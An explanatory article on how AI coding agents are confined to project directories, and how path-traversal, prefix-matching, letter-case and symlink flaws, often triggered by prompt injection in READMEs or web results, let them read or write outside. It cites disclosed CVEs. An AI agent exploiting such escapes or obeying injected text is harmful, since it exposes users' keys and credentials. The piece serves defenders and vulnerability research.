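# Path traversal, symlink and sandbox-boundary escapes in AI coding agents

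## How a coding agent is confined to a project directory

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor work this way, usually on a developer's computer and under the developer's user account. The developer starts the agent in a project directory. That directory and everything below it are the agent's workspace, and the agent should need permission to change anything outside it.

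An escape is any way for the agent to read or write outside the project directory without permission. Since 2025, researchers have steadily disclosed escapes in products from different companies. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reproduced escapes in Cursor, Codex and two Google tools, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Many of the disclosed bugs are of types that have been known for decades. One is path traversal, in which the way a file's path is written gives access to a file outside the permitted directory. It affected web servers long before language models could call tools.

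### One request, two routes

Suppose a developer, Ana, has these files:

```
/home/ana/
├── .ssh/
│   └── id_ed25519                  (a private key)
├── notes/
│   └── todo.txt
├── shop/                           (the workspace)
│   ├── shared -> /home/ana/notes   (a symbolic link)
│   └── src/
│       └── app.js
└── shop-old/
    └── src/
        └── app.js
```

Ana starts the agent in `/home/ana/shop` and types "edit src/app.js". The agent program sends her request to the model with a list of tools and their parameters. The model itself has no access to the disk. It produces text, which can include a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software on Ana's machine then carries out the call in one of two ways.

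On the first route, the model calls a file tool, which is a read, write or edit function that the agent program carries out itself. The call contains the path `src/app.js` and the change to make. The agent program works out which file the path refers to and runs a path check, the code that decides whether the requested path lies inside the workspace. It then checks the user's permission settings, opens the file and writes the change. All of this happens in one process, which can normally open any file Ana can. In *InversePrompt*, Beber notes that Claude Code runs with the current user's privileges. Only the agent program's own checks therefore prevent a file tool from opening `id_ed25519`. If they wrongly allow access, the operating system normally won't block it.

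On the second route, the model generates a shell command, such as one that runs the text editor `sed` on `src/app.js`. The agent program starts a shell as a child process, and the child opens the file. Before the command runs, the agent program can check only its text. That may be enough for `sed`, but a command that starts the project's test suite names no files and may open thousands of them, and no path check can list them in advance. Vendors therefore guard this route with an operating-system sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every attempt to open a file, so it can refuse the ones that break the rules. Child processes inherit these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the examples of git, package managers and test runners, which inherit the boundary when Codex starts them.

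Vendors differ in which of an agent's actions they sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while the file tools run directly on the host. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) and MCP servers (separate programs that offer the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) also run directly on the host. To put all of these behind one boundary, a user has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Cursor also sandboxes terminal commands, and has a separate setting that stops the agent from automatically changing files outside the workspace. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox covers both spawned commands and built-in file operations.

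Two separately written mechanisms usually confine the agent to `shop`, although Ana thinks of a single boundary. One mechanism can allow access to a file that the other blocks.

### From a path to a file

Both mechanisms have to turn a path into a location on disk. An absolute path, such as `/home/ana/shop/src/app.js`, starts at the root of the file system. A relative path starts at the working directory (cwd), the directory from which a process interprets relative paths. The relative path `src/app.js` leads to the file Ana means if the working directory is `/home/ana/shop`, but to the old copy if it is `/home/ana/shop-old`.

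Two dots in a path mean "one directory up". From `/home/ana/shop`, the path `../notes/todo.txt` leads to `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt`. The path `src/../../notes/todo.txt` leads to the same file, although it starts with a directory inside the workspace.

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file-system entry that redirects to another path. The entry `shared` in Ana's workspace redirects to `/home/ana/notes`, so `shared/todo.txt` is a third way to write the path of the same file. Its full form, `/home/ana/shop/shared/todo.txt`, contains no `..` and appears to be inside the workspace. An agent cannot reject every symlink, because ordinary systems contain many legitimate ones. On macOS, the temporary directory `/tmp` is itself a link to `/private/tmp`. Anthropic tells users of its sandbox runtime to grant write access to `/private/tmp`, because the macOS sandbox checks the resolved path.

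The remedy is canonicalization: turning a path into the one absolute path of the real file, with links and ".." resolved. All three spellings above become `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt`, which is plainly outside `/home/ana/shop`. A path check built on this takes four steps:

1. Join a relative path to the right working directory.
2. Resolve the result one component at a time, following each link and each ".." in the order they occur.
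3. Compare the outcome with the canonical path of the workspace, by whole directory names.
4. Open the file that passed the comparison, and no other.

Each step can go wrong. The result of the first depends on who chose the working directory. The result of the second depends on whether the program follows symlinks before it resolves `..`. A program that simplifies `shared/../shop-old` as text removes `shared/..` and gets `/home/ana/shop/shop-old`, a harmless path inside the workspace. The kernel follows the `shared` link into `notes` before going up a level, so it arrives at `/home/ana/shop-old`, outside the workspace. The third step fails if the program compares paths as strings, because `/home/ana/shop-old` begins with `/home/ana/shop`. Beber found that an early version of Claude Code compared paths this way.

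New files cause trouble too. An agent creates them constantly, and a file that does not exist yet has no real location to resolve, so the program has to resolve the parent directory and reason about the last component separately. And between the third step and the fourth, some other process can swap a directory for a link. Claude Code checks for this: when a tool opens an approved file, Anthropic writes, it confirms that the path still resolves to the location that passed the permission check. (Some kernels can resolve and confine a path in a single operation, which removes the gap.)

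### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

Seatbelt is the sandbox system built into macOS. Its `sandbox-exec` program runs a command under a profile, which is a list of rules about the operations the kernel will permit. Codex chooses a profile to match the user's sandbox mode. Cursor generates one that limits file and network access for a command and all its subprocesses.

On Linux, bubblewrap (`bwrap`) starts a process with its own view of the file system. It does this with namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes a separate set of mounted directories. Bubblewrap attaches chosen directories to this view, some read-only and some writable, and any directory it does not attach has no path there. Some distributions limit ordinary users' ability to create these namespaces. Codex shows a warning at startup if it cannot find `bwrap` or cannot create the namespace it needs.

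Landlock, also part of the Linux kernel, restricts access through rules alone. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the kinds of access to allow in each, and after that neither the process nor its children can expand that access. Paths look the same as before, but forbidden operations fail. Agents often add seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel), mainly to block network access.

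Vendors change their sandboxing mechanisms over time. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described Codex's Linux sandbox as a combination of Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI has since replaced Landlock with bubblewrap as the default. Cursor uses Landlock and falls back to bubblewrap. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Unlike Codex, it has no built-in sandbox for native Windows.

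The three products differ in whether the sandbox is on by default. Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user enables it. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a catalogue of administrators' settings, reports that if a user has enabled the sandbox but it cannot start, Claude Code by default prints a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. When the sandbox is running, commands can write to the working directory and to a temporary directory for the session, according to the site Arrange Act Assert.

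Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, projects under version control default to a mode called workspace-write. In this mode, the sandbox permits writing only under its writable roots, which are the current directory, temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and any directories the user adds. OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control.

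Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review, a mode that runs shell commands in the sandbox when they can work within its limits. Allowlisted commands run immediately, and commands that need wider access go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them.

| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands | Sandboxed commands may write to | Sandboxed commands may read | Network in the sandbox | Documentation |
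|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it | Working directory, session temporary directory | Beyond the workspace, except paths that settings deny | Restricted to permitted domains | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Codex | On | Workspace, including `/tmp` | Beyond the workspace, except paths that settings deny | Off | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode, where the command allows it | Workspace, temporary directories | Beyond the workspace | Built-in list of domains plus the user's own | Cursor, November 2026 |

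By default, these sandboxes mostly restrict writes rather than reads. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that `~/.ssh`, the directory that holds Ana's private key, is always readable under the default setting. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a stricter option that requires approval before the agent reads outside the workspace and hides most of `~/.ssh` from sandboxed commands. Restricting network access makes it harder for a command to send out a stolen key. But anything the agent reads into its conversation also goes to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.

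Some paths inside the workspace get extra protection. Codex keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, and Cursor blocks writes to files including git hooks and editor settings. Other programs on the machine read those files and may act on them.

### Approval prompts, directory trust and deny rules

An approval prompt asks the user for permission before the agent acts. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox limits what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going further. Under the usual policy, "on-request", Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to leave. Under "never", Codex doesn't ask, but the sandbox still applies.

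In Manual mode, approval prompts confine Claude Code to the project directory. It asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started, and before most shell commands. Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists file reads and searches as needing no approval, and edits and shell commands as needing it, so users see many prompts during an afternoon's work.

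People who answer dozens of prompts an hour stop reading them, so vendors have started asking less often. Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic says the file tools in this mode read outside the project directory without asking, though the program offers to block such reads when the first one occurs. Cursor lets its classifier decide whether a command that failed in the sandbox may run again outside it, and warns that the classifier can be too permissive or too strict. Codex offers an optional reviewer agent.

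These reviewers may well catch more than a tired human, but Anthropic describes its classifier as a control on single actions, not an isolation boundary. With fewer people looking at each path, more depends on the path check and the sandbox working correctly.

A prompt can also mislead. If it showed Ana the path `shared/todo.txt`, she would have little reason to suspect that the file was outside `shop`. When a write follows a link out of the working directories, Claude Code's prompt in auto mode shows the write's actual destination path.

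Directory trust applies when the user first opens a folder. A project's settings can include rules that let the agent take certain actions without a prompt. If the agent obeyed these at once, anyone who published a repository could grant themselves permissions on the machine of anyone who cloned it. Claude Code shows a trust dialog, and Anthropic specifies that a project's allow rules and extra directories take effect only after the user accepts it, while rules that restrict the agent apply immediately. Accepting covers the whole git repository, except for other repositories nested inside it. Non-interactive runs never show the dialog, so a script that launches Claude Code on an unfamiliar repository needs other precautions. Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user trusts the directory.

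A deny rule is a user setting that forbids the agent from reading or writing named paths. Claude Code evaluates deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt to the user, then allow rules, so no allow rule can make an exception to a deny rule. The agent program enforces these rules, not the model, so a line in a project's instruction file asking the model to leave `.ssh` alone influences what the model tries but doesn't change what the program permits.

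When a path contains a link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. Suppose Ana allows reads in `shop` and denies them in `notes`. The allow rule doesn't cover a request for `shared/todo.txt` because the real file is outside `shop`, and the deny rule blocks the request because the file is inside `notes`. If Claude Code cannot work out where a path leads, for example because its links form a loop, the file tools refuse the operation.

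Deny rules in the agent program don't cover every way a shell command can access a file. Claude Code applies them to commands it recognizes, such as `cat` and `sed`, and to files used for input or output redirection, but not to a Python script that opens a file itself, unless the sandbox is on. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the sandbox's own read restrictions do not apply to Claude Code's built-in Read tool. An administrator who wants to block access to a directory therefore has to consider both the deny rules and the sandbox restrictions.

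### An attacker who can choose the path

Ana is honest, and the attacker has no account on her machine but can write text where the agent will read it. Cohen and colleagues list READMEs, issues, documentation, dependencies, code comments, diffs, logs and web content as material an agent routinely reads. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, which is text in that material that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. The model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Training has made models better at telling the two apart, but they still can't do so reliably.

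*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws in Cursor, both since fixed, that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking on or approving anything. The attack began when the user made an innocent request and the agent fetched a web result or an MCP server response that contained the injection.

This changes which inputs a programmer can trust. On a web server, an attacker has always been able to send a file name, and developers have learned to check it. The attacker could not normally choose the server's working directory or create links on its disk. Local programs, for their part, took both on trust, because whoever could set them was usually already logged in as the user and had nothing to gain. (Shared Unix machines were the old exception: one user could plant a link in `/tmp` to trick a more privileged program.)

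A coding agent lets the model set all of these inputs. The model chooses the path and content of a write, and it can create a link with one tool call and ask to write through it with the next. In some agents the command tool also takes a working directory as a parameter, and both Codex and Cursor once derived part of the sandbox's writable area from it. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore control these values. Ravia argues that this turned familiar path bugs into remote attacks, which seems right. A repository can also supply links without prompt injection, because git stores symbolic links and recreates them when someone clones the project.

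An escape from the project directory can do a lot of damage because the home directory on the same machine often holds SSH keys, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. Writing outside the workspace can be as harmful as reading, because commands added to a shell's startup file run the next time the user opens a terminal.

Models often refuse injected instructions, but a boundary that holds only when the model refuses adds no protection beyond the refusal itself. A path check or sandbox should therefore be tested on the assumption that the model is already requesting the wrong file. The same test covers cases where there is no attacker and the model has made a mistake.

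Disclosed flaws usually have an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of known vulnerabilities. The identifier includes a year and a number, as in CVE-2025-54794, the flaw Beber found in Claude Code's path comparison. Many flaws also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Both of Ravia's Cursor flaws scored 9.8. Vendors who publish advisories on GitHub also use GitHub identifiers, which begin with GHSA.

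A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the underlying mistakes. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a program builds a path from outside input and fails to keep it within the intended directory. An agent has this weakness if it accepts `../notes/todo.txt` as part of `shop` or mistakes `shop-old` for `shop`. CWE-59 is link following, in which a program opens a file by name without checking whether the name leads, through a link, to a file it should not touch. CWE-61 covers Unix symbolic links specifically, as when an agent accepts `shared/todo.txt` because its name looks local. The classes fit less well when the model has chosen the directory that paths are checked against, because a correct check can then still allow a write to the wrong place.

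## Checks that compare paths as text

A program can check whether a requested path is inside the workspace by comparing the two paths as strings. This is easy to write because nearly every programming language has a function that tests whether one string begins with another. In JavaScript, the language of Claude Code and many MCP servers, that function is `startsWith`. If the workspace is `/work/app`, then `/work/app/src/main.js` passes the test and `/etc/passwd` fails it. A programmer who tries only those two paths will wrongly think the check works.

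But the test also accepts a sibling directory whose name begins with the workspace's name, like Ana's `shop-old`. If the workspace is `/work/app`, the file `/work/app_old/keys` is outside it, but the file's path begins with `/work/app`, so `startsWith` returns true and the agent may open the file. Programmers call this mistake prefix matching.

Anthropic distributed Claude Code as obfuscated JavaScript, which is hard to read. Beber used a tool called WebCrack to recover a readable version, then asked Claude questions about it. In that early version, the path check amounted to one line:

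```js
function isPathWithinCwd(filePath) {
  return path.resolve(filePath).startsWith(path.resolve(originalCwd));
}
```

The function `path.resolve` comes with Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It makes a relative path absolute and works out any `.` and `..`. A simple attempt to leave the workspace therefore failed, because `/work/app/../../etc/passwd` became `/etc/passwd` before the comparison. But `path.resolve` doesn't look at the disk, so it can't follow symlinks. It also removes a trailing slash, so even a workspace written as `/work/app/` would have lost the slash that could have kept `app_old` out.

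### Comparing whole directory names

The smallest fix is to add a separator to the end of the permitted directory and test whether the path begins with `/work/app/`. The check then rejects `/work/app_old/keys`, which has an underscore where the slash should be. It also rejects the workspace directory itself, `/work/app`, so the program has to accept that path separately. If the permitted directory already ends in a separator, adding another breaks the check. The root directory `/` becomes `//`, which no normal path begins with, so the check rejects every file on the disk.

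Another way is to split both paths at the separators and compare the parts. The workspace splits into `work` and `app`, and the other path splits into `work` and `app_old`, so the second parts differ. Python's `is_relative_to` works like this, but it treats `..` as an ordinary part, so it accepts `/work/app/../app_old/keys`, whose first two parts are `work` and `app`.

A program can also work out the relative path from the workspace to the file. For `/work/app_old/keys` that is `../app_old/keys`, and a route that starts by going up a level leads outside. People tend to shorten this test to "does the result begin with two dots?", which is wrong in both directions. It refuses a file in the workspace named `..cache`, which is an odd name but a legal one. And on Windows there is no relative route from one drive to another, so Node.js returns an absolute path such as `D:\keys`. That doesn't begin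 with two dots, and the shortened test accepts it. A fuller version is still short:

```js
function isInside(root, target) {
  const rel = path.relative(root, target);
  return rel === "" ||
    (rel !== ".." &&
     !rel.startsWith(".." + path.sep) &&
     !path.isAbsolute(rel));
}
```

The table shows how each comparison treats six paths if the program does nothing to them first. The workspace is `/work/app`, and `shared` is a link to a directory outside it.

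| Requested path | Where the file is | Text prefix | Prefix with separator | Whole parts | Relative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/app/src/main.js` | Inside | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| `/work/app` | The workspace itself | Allows | Refuses (wrong) | Allows | Allows |
| `/work/app_old/keys` | Outside | Allows (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/work/app/../app_old/keys` | Outside | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Refuses |
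| `/work/APP/src/main.js`, on a disk that ignores case | Inside | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) |
| `/work/app/shared/todo.txt` | Outside | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) |

All four comparisons get the last two rows wrong, because the answer depends on the disk and not on the text. (The row on letter case assumes a Mac. On Windows, the Node.js function for relative paths ignores case.)

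Programmers can use existing code for these checks. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* describes `safe_join`, a function in the official Python toolkit for MCP servers that joins a requested path to a base directory and raises an error if the result leads outside it. An MCP server listed on Glama has another checking function, which normalizes both paths and throws an error if either is relative. It also rejects any path that contains a null byte, a character with the value zero. Some system software treats that character as the end of a string, so a program could check one path and open a shorter one.

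### The same bug in two Anthropic products

*EscapeRoute* describes prefix matching that Beber found in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server before turning to Claude Code. The server, a small Node.js program, gives applications such as Claude Desktop a set of file tools. The user names one or more "allowed directories" when starting it, and the server is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. Beber, who works for the security company Cymulate, found and reported the flaw (CVE-2025-53110) on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July.

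The server's check was more thorough than the one in Claude Code. It made the path absolute, simplified it and compared it with the allowed directories. Then it had the operating system resolve any links and compared the result again. Both comparisons used `startsWith`, so a file in a sibling directory such as `/work/app_old` passed twice. Canonicalization produces the right path, but a faulty comparison can still accept it. (Beber reported a second flaw in the same code, CVE-2025-53109, which involved symbolic links and faulty error handling.)

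During the tests, the server gave Claude access to a directory that was not on the server's list. Claude later commented that the directory was not on the list and that this might be a security vulnerability.

In the patch, the maintainers replaced `startsWith` with a dedicated function, `isPathWithinAllowedDirectories`, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*.

Beber then looked for the same flaws in Claude Code, reasoning that Anthropic had designed both products, possibly with the same developers, and that they might share oversights. Beber found the prefix comparison, which became CVE-2025-54794. Beber also found the link flaw, but judged it outside the scope of what Claude Code allows. Beber advises testing related products whenever one of them turns out to have a weakness.

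The prediction was good, though shared developers may not be the whole explanation. `startsWith` is the first function many programmers would think of, and it gives the right answer on every path they are likely to try, so teams with no connection to each other could easily write the same line.

Anthropic fixed the flaw, which affects all earlier versions of Claude Code, in version 0.2.111, while the product was still a research preview. The public record, MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025), dates from 5 August 2025, after the fix had reached most users. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), installations with automatic updates received the fix on release, and Anthropic forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update.

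To exploit the prefix flaw, an attacker had to get untrusted text into Claude Code's context. There also had to be a directory beside the workspace whose name began with the workspace's full name, or the attacker had to be able to create one. Developers often have such a directory by accident, with a name like `app-backup`, `app-infra` or `app-v2` beside `app`. A directory that the attacker creates contains nothing worth stealing, but Beber points out that a link combined with the flaw could give access to the whole file system.

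These conditions probably account for some of the disagreement about severity. GitLab scores the Claude Code flaw 9.1 under an older edition of CVSS, and MITRE scores it 7.7 under a newer one. Only the newer edition has a field for conditions that must already hold on the target machine. The Filesystem server's flaw has a similar spread, with 9.6 from GitLab under the older edition and 7.3 from Beber.

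Sources also disagree about which version of the Filesystem server contains the fix. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), lists 0.6.3 and 2025.7.01 as patched but recommends upgrading to 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. The text in OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025) gives 0.6.4 in both places. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists only 2025.7.1 as fixed, and Beber also recommends that version.

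Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem*, a list of the package's versions on the npm registry, shows 0.6.2 followed by 2025.1.14, 2025.3.28 and 2025.7.1, with no 0.6.3 or 0.6.4. Users should therefore install 2025.7.1 or later.

The maintainers' advisory makes another, potentially more harmful error by listing only versions before 2025.3.28 as affected, which implies that 2025.3.28 is safe. GitLab lists that release as affected, and the version number suggests it came out two days before Beber found the bug.

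### Dots, tildes and capital letters

Many strings can refer to the same file, so comparing paths as text is reliable only after the program has reduced them to a single form. A program can handle `..` by resolving the path before comparing it. Some programs filter the text instead. Rejecting any path that contains two dots blocks harmless requests and doesn't stop absolute paths. Deleting every `../` is worse, because the remaining characters can form a new one.

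Order also matters for the tilde, which is shorthand for the user's home directory. If a program compares `~/notes` with the workspace before expanding the tilde, the path appears to be inside a workspace subdirectory named `~`. The Filesystem server expanded the tilde first.

A server must also resolve relative paths from the right directory. In August 2025, a Windows user reported on GitHub that the Filesystem server had refused to open a log file inside the allowed directory. It refused because it had joined the request's relative path to `C:\Windows\system32`. If that starting directory had been allowed, the server would have opened or created the wrong file.

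Letter case has caused a more serious flaw. `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` are normally two files on Linux, but Windows and macOS treat them as one by default. Cursor asked for the user's confirmation before the agent changed certain configuration files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`. That file lists MCP servers for Cursor to start, so anyone who controls its contents can run a program on the developer's machine.

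Brett Gustafson of the AI security company Lakera found that Cursor recognized the protected files only by their exact spelling. If the agent wrote to the same name with different capitals, Cursor treated it as a new file and skipped the prompt, while the operating system wrote to the protected one. A redundant `.` in the path had the same effect. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-59944, dates from 3 October 2025 (GCVE, 2025). The flaw affects versions up to 1.6.23 (NVD, *CVE-2025-59944 Detail*). Version 1.7 normalizes the path and ignores case when comparing it.

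A missed match is dangerous when the list contains protected files, because the program lets the write through and nobody notices. When the list contains permitted directories, failing to recognize a different spelling only makes the program refuse a request it should have allowed, and the user reports a bug. Ignoring case is therefore safe for protected files on every system, since at worst it causes an unnecessary prompt. It is not safe for permitted directories on Linux, where it would let an agent confined to `/work/app` into a separate directory called `/work/App`.

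The annoying kind of bug still turns up. On 8 November 2026, Devin (2026) listed a fix that lets its desktop coding agent save edits on Windows even if the agent capitalizes a file name differently.

A program can avoid guessing whether two paths match by asking the operating system for each path as the disk stores it, but this works only for files that already exist. Lowercasing both paths is an imperfect substitute because the rules for upper and lower case differ between alphabets. macOS also treats two names as the same if they differ only in the bytes used to encode an accented letter such as é.

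### Windows paths and file addresses

Windows has more ways to write a path than Linux or macOS. Most programs accept both slashes and backslashes as separators. Long names can have an older short form. Windows normally ignores a dot or space at the end of a name, so two different strings can refer to the same file. Each drive has its own root, and files on another computer have network (UNC) paths, which begin with two backslashes and the server name.

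UNC paths still caused trouble in the Filesystem server after the patch for prefix matching. A user who had made a network share the allowed directory reported on GitHub that the server refused every file in it. According to the report, Node.js's path functions could drop one of the two leading backslashes. The resulting path looked like a directory on the `C:` drive that was not on the allowed list.

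Christian Sidak proposed a fix for the comparison. In April 2026, another contributor noted that three other places in the server also mishandled UNC paths. In one of them, the program added a separator to a network path that already ended in one, and the doubled separator made the comparison fail. The separator test fails on the root directory for the same reason.

All these failures blocked legitimate work and exposed nothing. But they put pressure on maintainers, because the quickest way to stop the complaints is to skip part of the check for the kind of path that fails. Any such exception needs tests with paths both inside and outside the allowed directory, and Sidak added both kinds.

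A local file's location can also be given as a URI, an address in the style of a web link, which a check written for ordinary paths may never examine. According to *CVE-2025-66389* (June 2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, GitHub Copilot 1.372.0 could use URIs to reach files outside the workspace without the user's approval. INCIBE does not mention a fix.

Google's MCP code for the Dart programming language compares URIs in parts, as described in Dart's *Be more flexible about roots by comparing canonicalized paths*. It first compares the scheme and authority, which give the type of address and the machine, and then compares the canonicalized paths.

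### Tools with little or no path check

In the Claude Code and Filesystem server cases, the developers wrote a check that contained a mistake. Researchers have also reported agents that opened files outside the project, apparently without any check to block them.

*Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes an attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. HiddenLayer hid instructions in a project's README file, and the agent followed them, reading a file elsewhere on the disk and then overwriting it. This happened even though HiddenLayer had turned off automatic execution and put the file-writing tool on the deny list. The flaw, CVE-2025-62353, has a severity score of 9.8. HiddenLayer tested the product from the outside, so it is not certain whether Windsurf lacked a path check or had one that failed.

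HiddenLayer published its advisory on 17 October 2025. According to the timeline in its companion advisory on another flaw in the same versions, *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025), the company wrote to the vendor on 1 August and again two weeks later, and had no response by 18 September.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has since fixed the path traversal. HiddenLayer lists versions up to 1.12.12 as affected, while the description in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-62353* (2025) covers all versions. On 2 September 2026, the security company Tenable added a test for the flaw to its vulnerability scanner. The change log, Tenable's *Codeium Windsurf パストラバーサルの脆弱性(CVE-2025-62353)* (2026), includes a code that means "official fix" but no version number. In the same entry, Tenable states that no exploits are known, although HiddenLayer had described a working one, so the code is weak evidence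 of a fix.

Devin Desktop is probably Windsurf's successor, since its release notes mention a "legacy Windsurf directory". Since 2 December 2026, its local agent has been able to ask the user for approval to add a folder from outside the workspace. This suggests that Devin now treats the workspace as a boundary, but anyone still running an old copy of Windsurf has no published version number to check against.

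HiddenLayer reported a similar flaw in Qodo Gen, a coding assistant that works inside editors. According to GCVE, every version could read files outside the current project. In September 2026, HiddenLayer also disclosed that Mistral's agent, Vibe, automatically approved many shell commands without applying its workspace restrictions to them.

An update can also break a working check. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32018* covers a regression in Cursor, present from version 0.45.0 until 0.48.7, that let the agent write outside the open workspace automatically under certain conditions. The description calls the flaw highly impractical to exploit because it required deliberate prompting. Cursor also still displayed the edited file for review, so the user would probably have noticed the change. Automated tests that request files outside the workspace are a simple way to catch this kind of regression before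 release.

Copilot Chat, the extension that added an agent to Microsoft's editor VS Code, had a guard much like Cursor's, meant to stop the agent from freely editing sensitive files such as `.vscode/settings.json`. An attacker could get around it. Microsoft (2025) classified the flaw, CVE-2025-62449, as path traversal and credited Philip Tsukerman of the security company CyberArk. According to the developers' advisory, GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), the fix was to validate the paths given to the edit tools, so the earlier validation was evidently missing or inadequate. Microsoft and the advisory's text both place the fix in version 0.32.5, but the advisory's list of patched versions has 0.32.0.

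The developers published another advisory with the same title that day, GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), for CVE-2025-62222. It describes a guard that covered changes to existing files but not the creation of new ones. A project without a settings file would have been exposed however well the guard compared paths.

Both 2025 flaws are fixed, and Microsoft has since merged the extension into VS Code. On 9 June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another path-traversal flaw in Copilot Chat, CVE-2026-45482, which has a score of 8.4 and is fixed in VS Code 1.123.2. Microsoft describes bypassed authentication and impersonation, which are hard to reconcile with path traversal, and does not identify the check that failed.

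## Symbolic links that lead out of the project

A path check can handle `..`, sibling directories and letter case correctly and still approve the wrong file if the path contains a symbolic link. The check tests the link's own path, which is inside the workspace, but the operating system opens the file that the link leads to.

Suppose Ana clones a repository into `shop`, and its file `docs/setup.md` is a symbolic link to `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt`. She asks the agent to summarize the documentation.

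1. The model calls the read tool with the path `docs/setup.md`.
2. The agent program joins this to the working directory and gets `/home/ana/shop/docs/setup.md`.
3. The path check compares that text with `/home/ana/shop`. The route from one to the other never goes up a level, so the check allows the request.
4. The program passes the same text to the kernel and asks it to open the file.
5. The kernel works through the path one component at a time. At `setup.md` it finds a link, reads the path stored there and continues to `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt`.
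6. Ana's account may read that file, so the kernel opens it for the program.

The program receives an ordinary open file, with no sign that the kernel followed a link. The comparison in step 3 was correct, but it covered only the name. Lecture slides from UT Austin say of a similar example, "The name is inside /repo; the object is outside it." The slides recommend canonicalizing the path first.

Some programmers try to block symbolic links with `O_NOFOLLOW`, a flag that makes the kernel on Linux and macOS refuse to open a path whose last component is a link. The kernel still follows linked directories earlier in the path. A tool that relied on the flag would refuse to open `docs/setup.md` if `setup.md` were a link, but it would open `shared/todo.txt` even if `shared` were a link to a directory outside the project.

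### Where the links come from

Symbolic links often arrive with the code, because Git recreates them in each clone. Git stores a link as its target path, plus a marker that identifies it as a link, and doesn't check whether that path leads outside the clone. A new link is easy to overlook in a code review because it looks much like a file with one short line of text.

The author of a malicious repository has to guess the path of the link's target. The path `/etc/passwd` is the same on nearly every Linux machine, but the path to Ana's private key contains her user name, and the link can't use `~` instead because the kernel doesn't expand it. On Windows, Git often writes a plain text file instead of a link, because ordinary accounts can't create symbolic links by default. Those accounts can create directory junctions, which redirect one directory to another. Anthropic says that Claude Code's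 check covers junctions too.

The agent can also create a link itself, with a shell command or by unpacking an archive that contains one. A sandbox normally allows this, since the link is a new entry in the workspace and creating it doesn't touch the target. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command could once create a link, and an unsandboxed file tool could then follow it and write to the target (CVE-2026-39861).

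### Reading and writing through a link

When an agent reads a file through a symbolic link, the file's contents go to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation. If the agent is following injected instructions, it can also copy the contents into a file that the user later publishes, or into a web request if it has network access.

A write through such a link can give an attacker control of the user's account by adding commands to a shell startup file or a script that the user runs every day. Those commands run outside the agent's sandbox, so limits such as Codex's block on network access don't apply to them.

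Whether a write changes a link's target also depends on how the tool writes the file. A program that opens an existing file and replaces its contents follows the link and changes the target. Many editors instead write a temporary file and rename it over the old name, which replaces the link with an ordinary file and leaves the target unchanged. This helps only when the link is the last component of the path. If a directory earlier in the path is a link out of the workspace, the new file still ends up outside.

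### A Codex command that skipped the sandbox

Codex's workspace-write mode is meant to keep the agent's writes under the writable roots unless the user permits more. Because of a flaw in versions before 0.12.0, CVE-2025-55345, an agent run in a malicious repository could follow a symbolic link out of the working directory and overwrite a file elsewhere, which could let the attacker run code. JFrog's *Codex CLI Symlink Arbitrary File Overwrite* (2025) credits the discovery to Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at the security company.

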